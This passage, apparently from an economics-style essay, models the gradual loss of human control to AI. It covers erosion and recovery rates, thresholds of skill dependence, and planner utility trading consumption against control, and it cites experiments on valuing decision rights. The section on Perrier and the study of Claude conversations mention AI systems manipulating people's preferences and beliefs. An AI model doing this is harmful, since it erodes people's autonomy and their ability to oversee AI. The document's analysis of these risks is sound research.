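Sustaining a positive $r$ may be hard. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes public institutions that move their best analysts from long-term work to one crisis after another. Once expertise falls below some level, rebuilding it competes for money with emergencies and with AI systems that already do the job, so a sensible administrator keeps postponing it. As a result, $r$ is close to zero even though nobody forbids recovery. Sahoo proposes protecting the budgets of long-term institutions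 and requiring people to deliberate on a set of important decisions themselves. Both would reduce efficiency, which Sahoo accepts in order to preserve the ability to govern.

Retraining also requires knowledge to teach. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, discusses a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who work out an answer themselves also add a little to society's shared knowledge, and AI that supplies the answer removes that contribution. Kallel cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as partial evidence, though he doesn't think collapse is inevitable. If recovery draws on shared knowledge, $r$ should fall as AI use rises.

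People may also need some control to regain more. A parliament, for example, can reclaim a power only while it can still pass and enforce laws. A model can represent this by multiplying the recovery term by $h$, which gives $rh(1-h)$. Control then settles at $1-\kappa a/r$ if $\kappa a$ is smaller than $r$, and otherwise falls toward zero. At the same rates as before, any intensity above 0.4 eventually leaves people with almost no control. The table shows the share of decisions that people keep in each case, with $a=1$, $\kappa$ at 5 percent and, in the cases with recovery, $r$ at 2 percent.

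| Years of full AI use | No recovery | Recovery | Recovery that requires control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 64% | 63% |
| 40 | 14% | 33% | 21% |
| 100 | 1% | 29% | 3% |

The three paths are almost the same after ten years but describe very different societies after a hundred, so a decade of good data on $h$ might not be enough to tell which kind of recovery applies.

### A point of no return

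In all the cases with recovery, people who stop using AI regain control eventually. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a process that may not reverse, because reliance on AI responds to how well people perform without it. They track human capability $H$, which is a measure of skill and not the same thing as $h$, and delegation $D$, the fraction of tasks that people give to AI. Both run from 0 to 1:

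$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D,$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\lambda(K-H) + \mu\bar D\right].$$

The first equation sets learning against forgetting. People learn at rate α, but only from tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster when they already know something. They forget at rate β in proportion to how much they delegate. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn slowly from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability $K$ exceeds their own, with sensitivity λ, and when delegation is common around them. The average level of delegation is $\bar D$, and μ is the strength of this social pressure. (The original uses γ and δ for λ and μ.)

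For any $K$ below 1 there are two stable states. In one, people are fully capable and delegate nothing. In the other, they have no capability and delegate everything. A society's starting point determines which one it reaches. If people are better than the AI and few others delegate, they keep doing the work and stay good at it. If their skill slips below the AI's, they delegate more, practice less and fall further behind.

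*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result with different equations. When delegation is constant, skill settles at a single level, given by a formula very close to the one for $h^*$ but with practice in place of recovery. Two stable outcomes appear only when people adjust their delegation to recent performance. Better AI makes the low-skill outcome reachable from more starting points and extends the period in which delegating looks like a good idea. A threshold can also arise without this adjustment. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), capability has a minimum viable level even when the intensity of AI use is constant, and users who fall below it keep declining.

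Park and colleagues put the critical level of AI capability, $K$, at about 0.85, based on simulations. In their equations alone, the capable state stays stable until $K$ reaches 1. They simulated 100 people over 200 steps, starting with a human capability of about 0.8. The average final capability was above 0.8 when $K$ was below 0.8, but only 0.59 at a $K$ of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.9. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse at a $K$ below 1 to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary out of the capable state. The starting point probably matters too. Any AI with a $K$ above 0.8 is better than the average simulated person at the start, so delegation begins rising immediately. When they ran the equations from a human capability of 0.95, people stayed near full capability for every $K$ below 1.

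$K$, measured as the ratio of AI scores to expert scores on four exams and coding tests, was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Models have improved so much since then that $K$ is probably at or near its maximum of 1 on this measure. At that point, full dependence is the only stable state left in the equations. So either a general collapse of human skill has begun, or test scores poorly predict what people will delegate.

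Mandatory practice preserves only part of people's capability. At a $K$ of 0.9, requiring people to do 20 percent of their tasks without AI raises their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, but people still end up with less than a third of full competence. Requiring 40 percent raises final capability to 0.53. AI breakdowns have a similar effect because they force people to practice. If the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, final capability rises from 0.127 to 0.346.

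The claim that dependence is practically irreversible needs qualification. The paper's supplement estimates that, once the AI is gone, people with zero capability would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of full capability. But the main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same value of ε, and solving the paper's equation with the supplement's values gives about 92. The 2,000 figure seems to come from applying the very slow initial learning rate to the whole recovery, although learning speeds up as skill returns. The delegation equation is a stronger reason to expect dependence to last. In it, incapable people with a capable AI available have no reason to take tasks back, so practice never restarts unless somebody withdraws the AI, which would be very hard for a society that depends on it for everything.

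Skill is also different from control. Most sailors can no longer navigate by the stars, but they still decide where to go. *Who's in Charge?* uses celestial navigation as an example of a lost skill that doesn't disempower anyone. Highly skilled people can also lose all influence if an institution stops consulting them. Capability probably affects $h$ mostly through recovery, because people who can't do a job or check the result would struggle to take it back. If so, the threshold is the point where $r$ collapses.

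### Will people stay independent enough to keep control?

If independence from AI is costly, people may keep too little of it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study this with a model of natural selection. Independent people have fewer children than people who rely on AI, by a proportion $c_H$. In each human generation there is also a probability $p_H$ that the AI fails, and then only independent people have children. For a group in which a share $f$ is independent, long-run growth per generation is

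$$p_H \log\left[f(1-c_H)\right] + (1-p_H)\log(1-c_H f).$$

This is highest at $f = p_H/c_H$, or at full independence if the ratio exceeds 1. Selection therefore favors just enough independence to insure against AI failures.

More reliable AI can leave people with less control. Lo and Zhao assume that people can limit the copying of AI systems that don't serve them, and that the strength of this limit is proportional to the share of people who are independent of AI. In one of their examples, independence reduces reproduction by 30 percent, and AI that serves people outgrows AI that doesn't only if more than 40 percent of people are independent. Selection produces that share only if the chance of an AI failure is above 12 percent per generation. If better engineering cuts the chance to 6 percent, independence falls to 20 percent, and the limit is too weak for AI that serves people to outgrow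 AI that doesn't. Park and colleagues find the same pattern for skill, which is lower when AI breaks down less often.

This gives a growth model a level at which control might settle, but little information about how fast it gets there. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so selection through births would be far slower than the competition between companies that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The same logic could apply to companies or institutions that grow or shrink within a few years, but Lo and Zhao don't model this. They say their model's main parameters are hard to estimate and its thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

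### Is there any evidence on the speed of erosion?

Park and colleagues calculate forgetting rates from four earlier studies, and these are the closest thing to measured rates. Converted to yearly rates, three of them are about 2 percent for airline pilots who use autopilot, 12 percent for people who navigate by GPS and 100 percent for doctors who use AI in colonoscopies. (A continuous rate of 100 percent means losing 63 percent within a year.) In the fourth study, students lost 17 percent over four sessions with GPT-4, which has no sensible yearly equivalent. The assumed κ of 5 percent falls inside this range, but the range is too wide to support that value over almost any other.

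Each of these rates is based on a single measured decline, and two of the declines are rough conversions. In the aviation case, 38 percent of pilots failed a test, which Park and colleagues treat as a 38 percent drop in average capability. The GPS figure comes from a correlation. They calculate every rate by assuming exponential decline, as in simple erosion, so the data give no reason to prefer a model with a threshold. They also say that current evidence bears on the decay rates, not on whether a threshold exists.

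They also fit their learning equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, it accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation across 102 scores. But they use internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, over a period that ended just as chatbots became popular, so the result applies to the internet at most. The fit also doesn't test their second equation, which creates the two stable states, because it takes delegation as an input instead of predicting it.

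*Who's in Charge?* provides data on real AI use, though it doesn't measure control itself. Automated classifiers rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1 percent of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, since the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more positively than average, so they may want some of this erosion of control.

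These results do not give a value for κ. The study rates single conversations for a potential harm, while κ describes how fast people lose their share of all consequential decisions, most of which never appear in a chat. If the rate rose from one chat in a thousand to two, $h$ could have fallen a lot or not at all.

In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. Because these figures are simulated, they don't fill the gap in measured evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding such thresholds and measuring what interventions achieve among the research still to be done.

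Estimating κ would require repeated measurements of who controls decisions in the same institutions and how intensively those institutions use AI. Suppose the share of decisions controlled by humans in a group of hospitals fell from 90 to 85 percent over two years of AI use at half intensity, equivalent to one year of full use. With no recovery, κ would be $\ln(0.90/0.85)$, or 5.7 percent. With recovery, the same fall could come from a higher κ partly offset by retraining. To separate loss from recovery, researchers would need hospitals that used AI at different intensities, or some that had stopped using it and tried to return decisions to human control.

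## What happens when control is added to utility?

The most direct way to make a planner care about control is to add it to utility. In Jones's model, a year of life at consumption $c$ is worth $u(c)$. Suppose that people also value the human decision share $h$, so that a year of life is worth

$$u(c)+\varphi\, w(h).$$

The function $w$ turns control into utility, and the control weight φ sets how much that utility counts relative to consumption. The planner will now give up some control if the extra consumption is large enough.

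Jones doesn't consider this extension. The results below are original illustrations that combine his inputs (10 percent growth, an extinction risk of 1 percent per year of AI use, and a year of life worth six years of consumption) with simple erosion at 5 percent a year. The erosion rate and every value of φ are assumptions, not estimates.

With today's consumption and control both set to 1, expected welfare after $T$ years of AI use is

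$$W(T)=e^{-\delta T}\left[u(c)+\varphi\, w(h)\right],\qquad c=e^{gT},\quad h=e^{-\kappa T}.$$

The planner stops when another year of AI brings no further gain, which requires

$$g\,c\,u'(c)-\varphi\kappa\,h\,w'(h)=\delta\left[u(c)+\varphi\, w(h)\right].$$

Control appears on both sides. On the left, its erosion reduces the benefit of another year of AI, which always counts against using more AI. On the right, control is part of the life that extinction would end. This effect can count in favor of using more AI, because people who have already lost most of their control have a little less to lose if humanity dies out.

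### Erosion as a cut in growth

The algebra is easiest when both utility terms are logarithmic. Then $u(c)=6+gT$ and $w(h)=\log h=-\kappa T$, so expected welfare becomes

$$W(T)=e^{-\delta T}\left[6+(g-\varphi\kappa)T\right].$$

Setting its slope to zero gives $g-\varphi\kappa=\delta[6+(g-\varphi\kappa)T]$, and solving for $T$ gives

$$T^*=\frac{1}{\delta}-\frac{6}{g-\varphi\kappa}.$$

Jones's answer has the same form, with $g$ in place of $g-\varphi\kappa$, so losing control has the same effect as slower growth. With φ = 0.5, control eroding at 5 percent a year cancels 2.5 percentage points of growth, and the planner behaves as if AI raised growth to 7.5 percent instead of 10.

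| Control weight φ | Years of AI use | Consumption (today = 1) | Human decision share | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 54.6 | 14% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 25 | 12.2 | 29% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7.4 | 37% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 49% | 13% |
| 0.8 or more | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

A φ of 0.5 means that people would accept half as much control in return for 41 percent more consumption. Though not extreme, this attachment to control halves the amount of AI the planner wants, because Jones's planner gained little from the second 20 years. With φ = 0.5, the highest expected welfare the planner can reach is 6.14, compared with 6 without any AI. The cutoff at 0.8 comes from the first year of use, when the expected loss from extinction is 1 percent of 6, or 0.06. Growth net of erosion therefore has to exceed 6 percent for the planner to start using AI.

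In this version φ and κ matter only through their product, so a planner who cares half as much about control but expects it to erode twice as fast makes the same choice. A modeler therefore needs to estimate only the product, but the answer is still sensitive to it. With φ at 0.5, an erosion rate of 2 percent would give 33 years of AI, and any rate of 8 percent or more would give none. If control eroded as fast as skill does in the figures from Park and colleagues, the pilots' rate would give 33 years and the GPS users' rate would give none.

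The logarithm also makes a fall from 100 to 50 percent in the share of decisions people make exactly as bad as a fall from 2 to 1 percent, and utility falls without limit as control approaches zero. At today's consumption and φ = 0.5, a society in which people made about six in every million consequential decisions would be no better than an extinct one. This may seem reasonable to someone who thinks the last few decisions, such as whether to switch the systems off, are the ones that matter, but it will not to someone who thinks a comfortable life without influence is still much better than death.

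### More weight on control can mean more AI

A linear term, $w(h)=h$, avoids this. Each percentage point of control is worth the same amount, and losing all of it costs exactly φ. But because $h$ is 1 today, adding φ$h$ raises the value of being alive today from 6 to 6 + φ. Suppose for now that 6 was the right total and already included control. The constant in Jones's utility function then has to fall by φ to make room, and a year of life is worth

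$$6-\varphi+gT+\varphi e^{-\kappa T}.$$

Putting in the numbers and collecting terms, the stopping condition is

$$40+10\varphi-T=60\varphi\, e^{-0.05T}.$$

This gives 40 years at φ = 0, as it should. It gives 41.2 years at φ = 0.5 and 43 years at φ = 1, so a planner who cares about control uses more AI than one who doesn't.

By year 40, people control 13.5 percent of decisions. With φ = 0.5, another year of AI lowers utility by 0.0034 through lost control, because so little control remains to be lost. The control already lost has reduced the value of a year of life by 0.43, so the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of extinction is 0.0043 smaller than it would be if people were still in charge. This 0.0043 reduction is larger than the 0.0034 loss, so the planner keeps going a little longer.

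As φ continues to rise, the planner's choice stays near 44 years until φ reaches about 1.22, when the choice drops to zero. No value of φ makes this planner choose 10 or 20 years. The table gives expected welfare for three weights. Without AI, expected welfare is always 6.

| Years of AI use | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.87 |
| 20 | 6.29 | 6.03 | 5.88 |
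| 30 | 6.38 | 6.09 | 5.92 |
| 44 | 6.41 | 6.13 | 5.95 |
| 60 | 6.33 | 6.06 | 5.91 |

With φ = 0.5, welfare has one peak. Above φ = 0.8 it has two, one at zero years of AI and another past 40 years. Control erodes fastest in the early years, while each year of growth adds the same 0.1 units of logarithmic utility. The early years of AI therefore reduce welfare, and the later years make up for the loss. A planner who accepts the early losses has no reason to stop before welfare recovers. As φ rises, the later peak falls, and at about φ = 1.22 it drops below the welfare of not starting.

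A small disagreement about values can thus reverse the recommendation. A planner with φ = 1.2 runs the AI for about 44 years, accepts a 36 percent risk of extinction and leaves people with 11 percent of decisions, while one with φ = 1.25 never turns it on. At φ = 1.22, the planner rates the two options equally. Near this jump, the recommended $T$ is a very poor guide to how strong the case for it is, so it helps to know how close a model's φ is to the jump.

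The valley can also reverse the planner's advice. At φ = 1.3, the planner should refuse AI from the start. But suppose society uses it for three years anyway. Welfare has then fallen to 5.94, and continuing until about year 45 would raise it to 5.95, so the planner now recommends continuing. Its preferences haven't changed, but society has already lost much of the control it would have protected by refusing AI, and under simple erosion stopping won't bring that control back.

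This is a reason to be careful with the linear term, and perhaps to reject it. It implies that people who control 14 percent of decisions mind losing another percentage point exactly as much as people who control everything, and that their lives are less worth protecting. A modeler could accept the first implication and still be uncomfortable with the second, but cannot separate them within expected utility.

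### Does the value of life already include control?

Jones derives his figure of six from what people accept in exchange for small risks to their own lives. A worker who demands higher pay for a dangerous job is weighing the loss of everything that makes life worth living, including friends, health and, presumably, any satisfaction from living in a society that people run. On this reasoning, the figure already includes the value of control, so adding a separate term for control counts it twice.

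The size of the error depends on φ. If the planner adds φ$h$ on top of the original six, a year of life today is worth six and a half years of consumption at φ = 0.5, and seven at φ = 1. The stopping condition becomes

$$40-T=60\varphi\, e^{-0.05T}.$$

At φ = 0.5 the planner now stops using AI after 34.7 years instead of 41.2, and at φ = 1 it uses none. The optimum still jumps, but now does so just above φ = 0.8, where it drops from about 28 years to zero. So for any φ between roughly 0.8 and 1.2, whether the planner deploys AI for decades or not at all depends on what we take a wage premium for dangerous work to measure.

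One argument for adding control on top is that wages reveal only what a worker would lose personally. Suppose a roofer also wants humanity to go on governing itself long after he is dead. Avoiding a fall doesn't secure that, so his pay for taking the risk doesn't measure how much he wants it. The six therefore leaves out φ if the planner means φ to represent this kind of concern, but already includes it if φ represents the everyday benefit of living in a society that answers to people. Both could be true in part, in which case the right constant lies between the two versions, and data on risky jobs can't be used to determine where.

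The logarithmic version seems to avoid the problem only because it takes the present as its zero point. Since log 1 is zero, adding the term leaves today's value of life at six. A modeler who believed that control adds to the six could include a positive constant with the logarithm, and would then get less AI use.

Uncertainty about the value of life matters at least as much. With the consumption figure from Jones's later paper, a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. In the logarithmic version with φ = 0.5, that change alone lengthens AI use from 20 years to 40, which was Jones's original result when control had no value.

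### Richer people would pay more to keep control

All of these results change when the value of extra consumption falls faster. At γ = 2 and φ = 0.5, the logarithmic control term reduces AI use from 4.5 years to 1.5, the linear term with life held at six reduces it to 1.7, and the linear term added on top reduces it to 1.1. Adding control no longer lengthens AI use, and $T$ no longer jumps. In the version that holds life at six, $T$ declines smoothly to zero as φ approaches 0.8. Under logarithmic utility, later years could make up for earlier losses because each year of growth added the same amount of utility. At γ = 2, the utility gain from growth shrinks by about 10 percent a year while the control losses shrink by 5 percent, so later years never make up for earlier ones.

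A more general way to see the difference is to ask how much consumption people would give up for a little more control. The answer is the utility of control divided by the utility of consumption at the margin:

$$\frac{\varphi\, w'(h)}{u'(c)}=\varphi\, w'(h)\,c^{\gamma}.$$

With the linear term and φ = 0.5, someone who consumes 40,000 dollars a year would give up about 200 dollars of it, or 0.5 percent, to prevent the loss of one percentage point of human control. If consumption rises fourfold to 160,000 dollars, the amount rises to 800 dollars under logarithmic utility, which is still 0.5 percent. At γ = 2 it rises to about 3,200 dollars, or 2 percent, and at γ = 3 to nearly 13,000 dollars, or 8 percent. When γ is above 1, a richer society would give up a larger share of its consumption to keep control, because the marginal utility of consumption falls by a larger factor than consumption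 rises.

Environmental economists worked through this decades ago, with clean air or wild land in place of control. In Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, people get utility from ordinary consumption and from environmental quality. The value of the environment, measured in consumption, rises each year by

$$\frac{g_C-g_E}{\sigma},$$

where $g_C$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of consumption and environmental quality. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how readily people accept one in place of the other. If the price of environmental quality rose by 1 percent relative to other goods, people would buy σ percent less of it relative to those goods. Hoel and Sterner simulate consumption growth of 2.5 percent a year with an unchanging environment and σ = 0.5. The environment starts out as a tenth of the total value that people enjoy. It makes up half after 90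 years and nine-tenths after 180, without having improved at all. When σ is exactly 1 the share stays constant, and when it is above 1 the share shrinks.

Control changes much faster than that in the worked example. While AI is running, consumption grows at 10 percent a year and control falls at 5 percent, a gap of 15 points. The doubly logarithmic version has σ = 1, so the value of a unit of control rises 15 percent a year and doubles in less than five years. With σ = 0.5, it would rise 30 percent a year.

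These rates come from the shape of the utility function, and the available evidence suggests they may be too high. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) uses 735 pairs of income and willingness to pay from 396 survey studies of ecosystem services, and finds that willingness to pay rises by about 0.6 percent when income rises by 1 percent. In the additive model this elasticity is γ, which is at least 1 in every case considered here. If the elasticity for control were 0.6, quadrupling consumption would raise the payment for a point of control from 200 dollars to only about 460, and the payment would fall from 0.5 percent of consumption to about 0.3 percent.

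It's hard to know how far this evidence applies to human control. Surveys about forests and rivers are only indirect evidence of how people value self-government, and they compare people at today's incomes, not people fifty times richer. The elasticity also varies by type of service. Drupp and colleagues find an elasticity of about 0.4 for water purification and 0.9 for the spiritual and religious value of nature, which is probably closer to what people have in mind when they talk about humanity's place in the world. Even 0.9 is below 1, though, so none of their estimates by type supports a share that rises with income.

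### What pollution models add

In *Are There Limits to Growth?* (Stokey 1998), the environment first deteriorates as an economy grows and then recovers. When people are poor, the next unit of output is worth more to them than clean air, so they pollute freely. As they grow richer, they adopt increasingly strict regulation. Pollution falls in the long run only if γ exceeds 1, the same threshold above which people in the additive control model give up a rising share of consumption.

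The parallel with pollution suggests that society might hand decisions to AI while it is getting rich, then take them back once it is rich. This requires two things that simple erosion leaves out. First, control must be able to recover. Pollution models usually let nature recover on its own, whereas under simple erosion $h$ never rises. Second, society needs a way to keep producing while doing less damage, which environmental economists call abatement.

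Abatement can determine whether unlimited growth is optimal. Michel and Rotillon (1995), in *Disutility of pollution and endogenous growth*, study an economy in which pollution rises in proportion to output. Without abatement, a market economy grows forever, but optimal growth often stops because the harm from pollution overtakes the benefits of more output. The government should then tax capital, whereas it should subsidize capital in the same economy without pollution. Once abatement is possible, unlimited growth can be optimal whatever the form of the utility function.

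In the worked example, the planner can protect control only by using less AI, so the example resembles the economy without abatement. The equivalent of a smokestack filter would be a rule that slows the handover of decisions but reduces efficiency, such as a requirement that people review certain AI decisions and be able to reverse them. In the doubly logarithmic version, welfare depends on $g-\varphi\kappa$, so at φ = 0.5 a rule that cuts erosion from 5 to 2.5 percent is worth having if it lowers growth by less than 1.25 percentage points. A planner with that option would run AI for longer than one without it, and people would keep more control in each year of use.

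### Control as a multiplier

Adding control to utility assumes that the value of control doesn't depend on how well people live. Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, shows how much this kind of assumption can affect estimates of climate damage. He compares two models with γ = 2. In one, warming reduces the utility of consumption by a proportion, as if it raised the price of food or the need for air conditioning. In the other, warming subtracts from utility directly, which suits losses that money can't easily replace, such as biodiversity or health. Both models imply the same loss from 2 degrees of warming today. He calculates what share of present consumption people would give up to avoid 4 degrees of warming 150 years from now, if consumption grows at 2 percent a year and nobody discounts future utility. The answer is 0.4 percent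 in the proportional model and 7.5 percent in the additive one.

Weitzman says that basic principles give little reason to prefer either form, but that the choice may still drive policy. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, argue that the growing scarcity of environmental goods should raise their relative prices and so counteract discounting. When they put a utility function with this effect into a leading climate model, the best policy became far stricter. Weitzman shows that, with their parameter values, their function is identical to the additive one, though it looks quite different.

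Control could also multiply consumption instead of being added to utility. If people get utility from $c\,h^{\varphi}$, consumption does them less good when they have less say in what happens around them. Under logarithmic utility this changes nothing, because $\log(c\,h^{\varphi})=\log c+\varphi\log h$, and φ = 0.5 still gives 20 years. At γ = 2, the planner uses AI for 2.6 years, compared with 1.5 when the logarithm of control is added. With the multiplicative form, losing half their control is as bad for people as losing 29 percent of their consumption, however rich they are. When control is added linearly at γ = 2, the same loss is as bad as losing 20 percent of consumption at today's level and 50 percent at four times that level.

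A stronger view holds that control is a condition of a good life, so that it scales the value of living as a whole. A year of life is then worth $u(c)\,h^{\theta}$, and expected welfare becomes

$$W(T)=e^{-(\delta+\theta\kappa)T}\,u(c).$$

Here erosion acts like additional extinction risk. The planner solves Jones's original problem with δ replaced by $\delta+\theta\kappa$. To match φ = 0.5 at the start, θ must be one-twelfth. This adds 0.42 percentage points to a yearly risk of 1 percent and reduces AI use to 10.6 years under logarithmic utility. Because control is now measured in the same units as extinction risk, it has the advantage that longer lives have in Jones's second model. But this specification assumes that a life without any control is worth nothing, however comfortable it is.

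The following table compares all the forms. Each one values the first lost percentage point of control at half a percent of today's consumption, so a survey about a small loss today couldn't distinguish between them.

| How control enters | Years of AI use, logarithmic utility | Years of AI use, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 40 | 4.5 |
| Logarithm, added | 20 | 1.5 |
| Linear, added, life held at six | 41.2 | 1.7 |
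| Linear, added on top of six | 34.7 | 1.1 |
| Scales consumption | 20 | 2.6 |
| Scales the value of life | 10.6 | 1.4 |

With logarithmic utility, φ = 0.5 could justify between about 11 and 41 years of AI use, depending on the form of the control term. At γ = 2, the forms differ by less than two years, and all of them cut AI use by at least two-fifths.

### When AI changes what people want

Every version so far takes people's wants as given. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that people value autonomy and that it also shapes how they come to value anything else. Satisfying a want that a manipulative system planted in someone is less good than satisfying one they formed themselves. He writes a person's welfare as $W(x,r,s)$, where $x$ is consumption, $r$ the person's rights to make their own decisions, and $s$ the state of the institutions that govern delegation, manipulation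 and verification.

Perrier uses this to restate the first welfare theorem, which says that competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, provided that prices cover everything that affects people's welfare. He proves that the theorem still holds in an economy with advanced AI under further conditions. Among other things, everything about a person's autonomy that affects their welfare must have a price, an assigned owner or institutional protection, and nobody may manipulate how others form their preferences without compensation or regulation. An AI agent that buys things for someone must pursue that person's welfare, or any departure from that goal must show up as a cost. If neither condition holds, the person can lose welfare even though every market clears. Under some technical conditions, the loss is at most twice the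 largest gap between the agent's objective and the person's welfare.

The warning about manipulation applies to φ. Suppose people start with φ = 0.5, and years of pleasant dealings with AI systems persuade them that control doesn't matter. A planner who updates φ to zero would extend AI use from 20 years to 40 in the logarithmic version and record no loss from the control people gave up. A planner who keeps the original φ would overrule what people now say they want. Perrier concedes that autonomy can enter welfare as just another good when preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation. The additive model needs preferences to meet those conditions for as long as the AI runs.

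His framework doesn't offer a replacement for the additive term. The function $W$ can take almost any continuous form, so it contains nothing like φ that a modeler could assign a value to. His theorem also compares outcomes only when the institutional state $s$ is fixed. A planner who decides how many years to run an AI that takes over people's decisions is choosing among different institutional states, which the theorem doesn't rank.

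## Where could the weight on control come from?

The weight φ has so far been an assumption. Converting it into consumption makes it easier to judge whether a value is reasonable. Under logarithmic utility, a permanent cut of a share $x$ in consumption lowers utility by $-\log(1-x)$. In the linear form, losing all control lowers it by φ. The two losses are equally bad when

$$x=1-e^{-\varphi}.$$

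In the logarithmic form, losing all control is infinitely bad, so only partial losses have an equivalent. The table shows what three values of φ imply.

| Control weight φ | Losing all control is as bad as a consumption cut of (linear) | Raise needed to make up for it (linear) | Halving control is as bad as a consumption cut of (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 65% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 123% | 43% |
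| 1.22 | 70% | 239% | 57% |

The linear planner stops using AI entirely when φ reaches about 1.22, or about 0.8 if the value of control is added to the existing value of life. So to justify rejecting AI in this version of the model, one has to believe that living without any control is as bad as permanently losing more than half of one's income. Some people believe that. Whether most do is partly an empirical question, and economists have run relevant experiments.

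### Paying to be in charge

People can value control instrumentally, because it gets them better outcomes, or intrinsically, because they care about deciding for its own sake. φ should measure only the intrinsic value, since the model already counts consumption and survival. We can rarely tell the two apart from everyday behavior. For example, a patient who insists on choosing her own treatment may like to choose, or she may not trust the doctor.

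Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated them with a laboratory game. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can hand it to another player, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions, which usually favor different players, and chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success. Only the player in charge pays for the effort. The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over, without knowing what effort the agent has chosen. At that minimum, she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

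Suppose a principal would choose an effort of 50 herself. In one of the games, this gives her an even chance of 195 or 75 points after paying for her effort. She sets the agent's minimum at 60. If the agent takes over with exactly that effort and picks his own favorite version, she has a 60 percent chance of 190 points and otherwise gets 100. The second lottery is worth 19 points more on average, but her choice of minimum implies that she values the two equally.

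Her attitude to risk or her concern for the agent could explain this. So in the second part of the session, Bartling and colleagues showed each principal the lotteries her own choices had created, in random order and without mentioning the game. For each lottery, they asked for the smallest sure payment she would accept instead. Risk and the agent's payoffs can affect her answers just as they affected her choices in the game. If she still values the delegation lottery more than the one from keeping control, the difference is what she gave up to stay in charge.

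The 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent more than the control lotteries on average. The premium was positive for 83 percent of them and statistically significant in all ten games. The gap in expected payoffs was only 7.1 percent. The principals don't seem to have believed that being in charge would make them luckier, since 91 percent would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves.

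Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the premium in points, so it behaves more like a percentage of the stakes than a fixed amount. The premium was also larger when the two players' interests were closely aligned than when they conflicted strongly. Conflict raises the *instrumental* value of control, because an agent with different goals will make different choices, but the premium measures intrinsic value. Bartling and colleagues suggest that deciding feels better when the decision also helps the other person. If the same holds for AI, intrinsic value matters most when the AI's goals match people's, while much of the fear of a hostile AI concerns instrumental value.

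### Would people feel the same about a machine?

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment and closely matched the original results. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran it in France and Japan to find out why people pay for decision rights. In one treatment the agent was a person, in another it was a computer program that chose its effort at random, and in a third the same program acted for a person who had no say. If people pay to avoid being subject to someone else's decisions, the premium should shrink when a program replaces the human decision maker. If they pay for power over others, it should shrink when no other person is affected.

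Neither happened to a significant extent. The premium ranged from 13 to 25 percent across countries and treatments. The only motive with a clear positive effect was the desire to carry out one's own decision, which Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance. It was worth about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. They warn that the setting is abstract and demanding, and that people may still value power for the status it brings.

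A simpler method produces a smaller premium. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) adjusted two lotteries until a participant was indifferent between them, then asked what the participant would pay to make the choice instead of leaving it to a stranger. Because the participant values the lotteries equally, choosing has no instrumental value. The 1,422 participants would pay 5 percent of the expected value on average, but the median was under 1 percent. (The 2023 working paper, *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, put the average at 5.2 percent of expected utility.) While 54 percent would pay to choose, 27 percent would pay not to choose.

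Few experiments of this kind use AI, and those that do haven't produced a comparable premium. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), participants could delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI or to another person. They delegated too little to both, even when told that both would outperform them, but were more willing to delegate to the AI.

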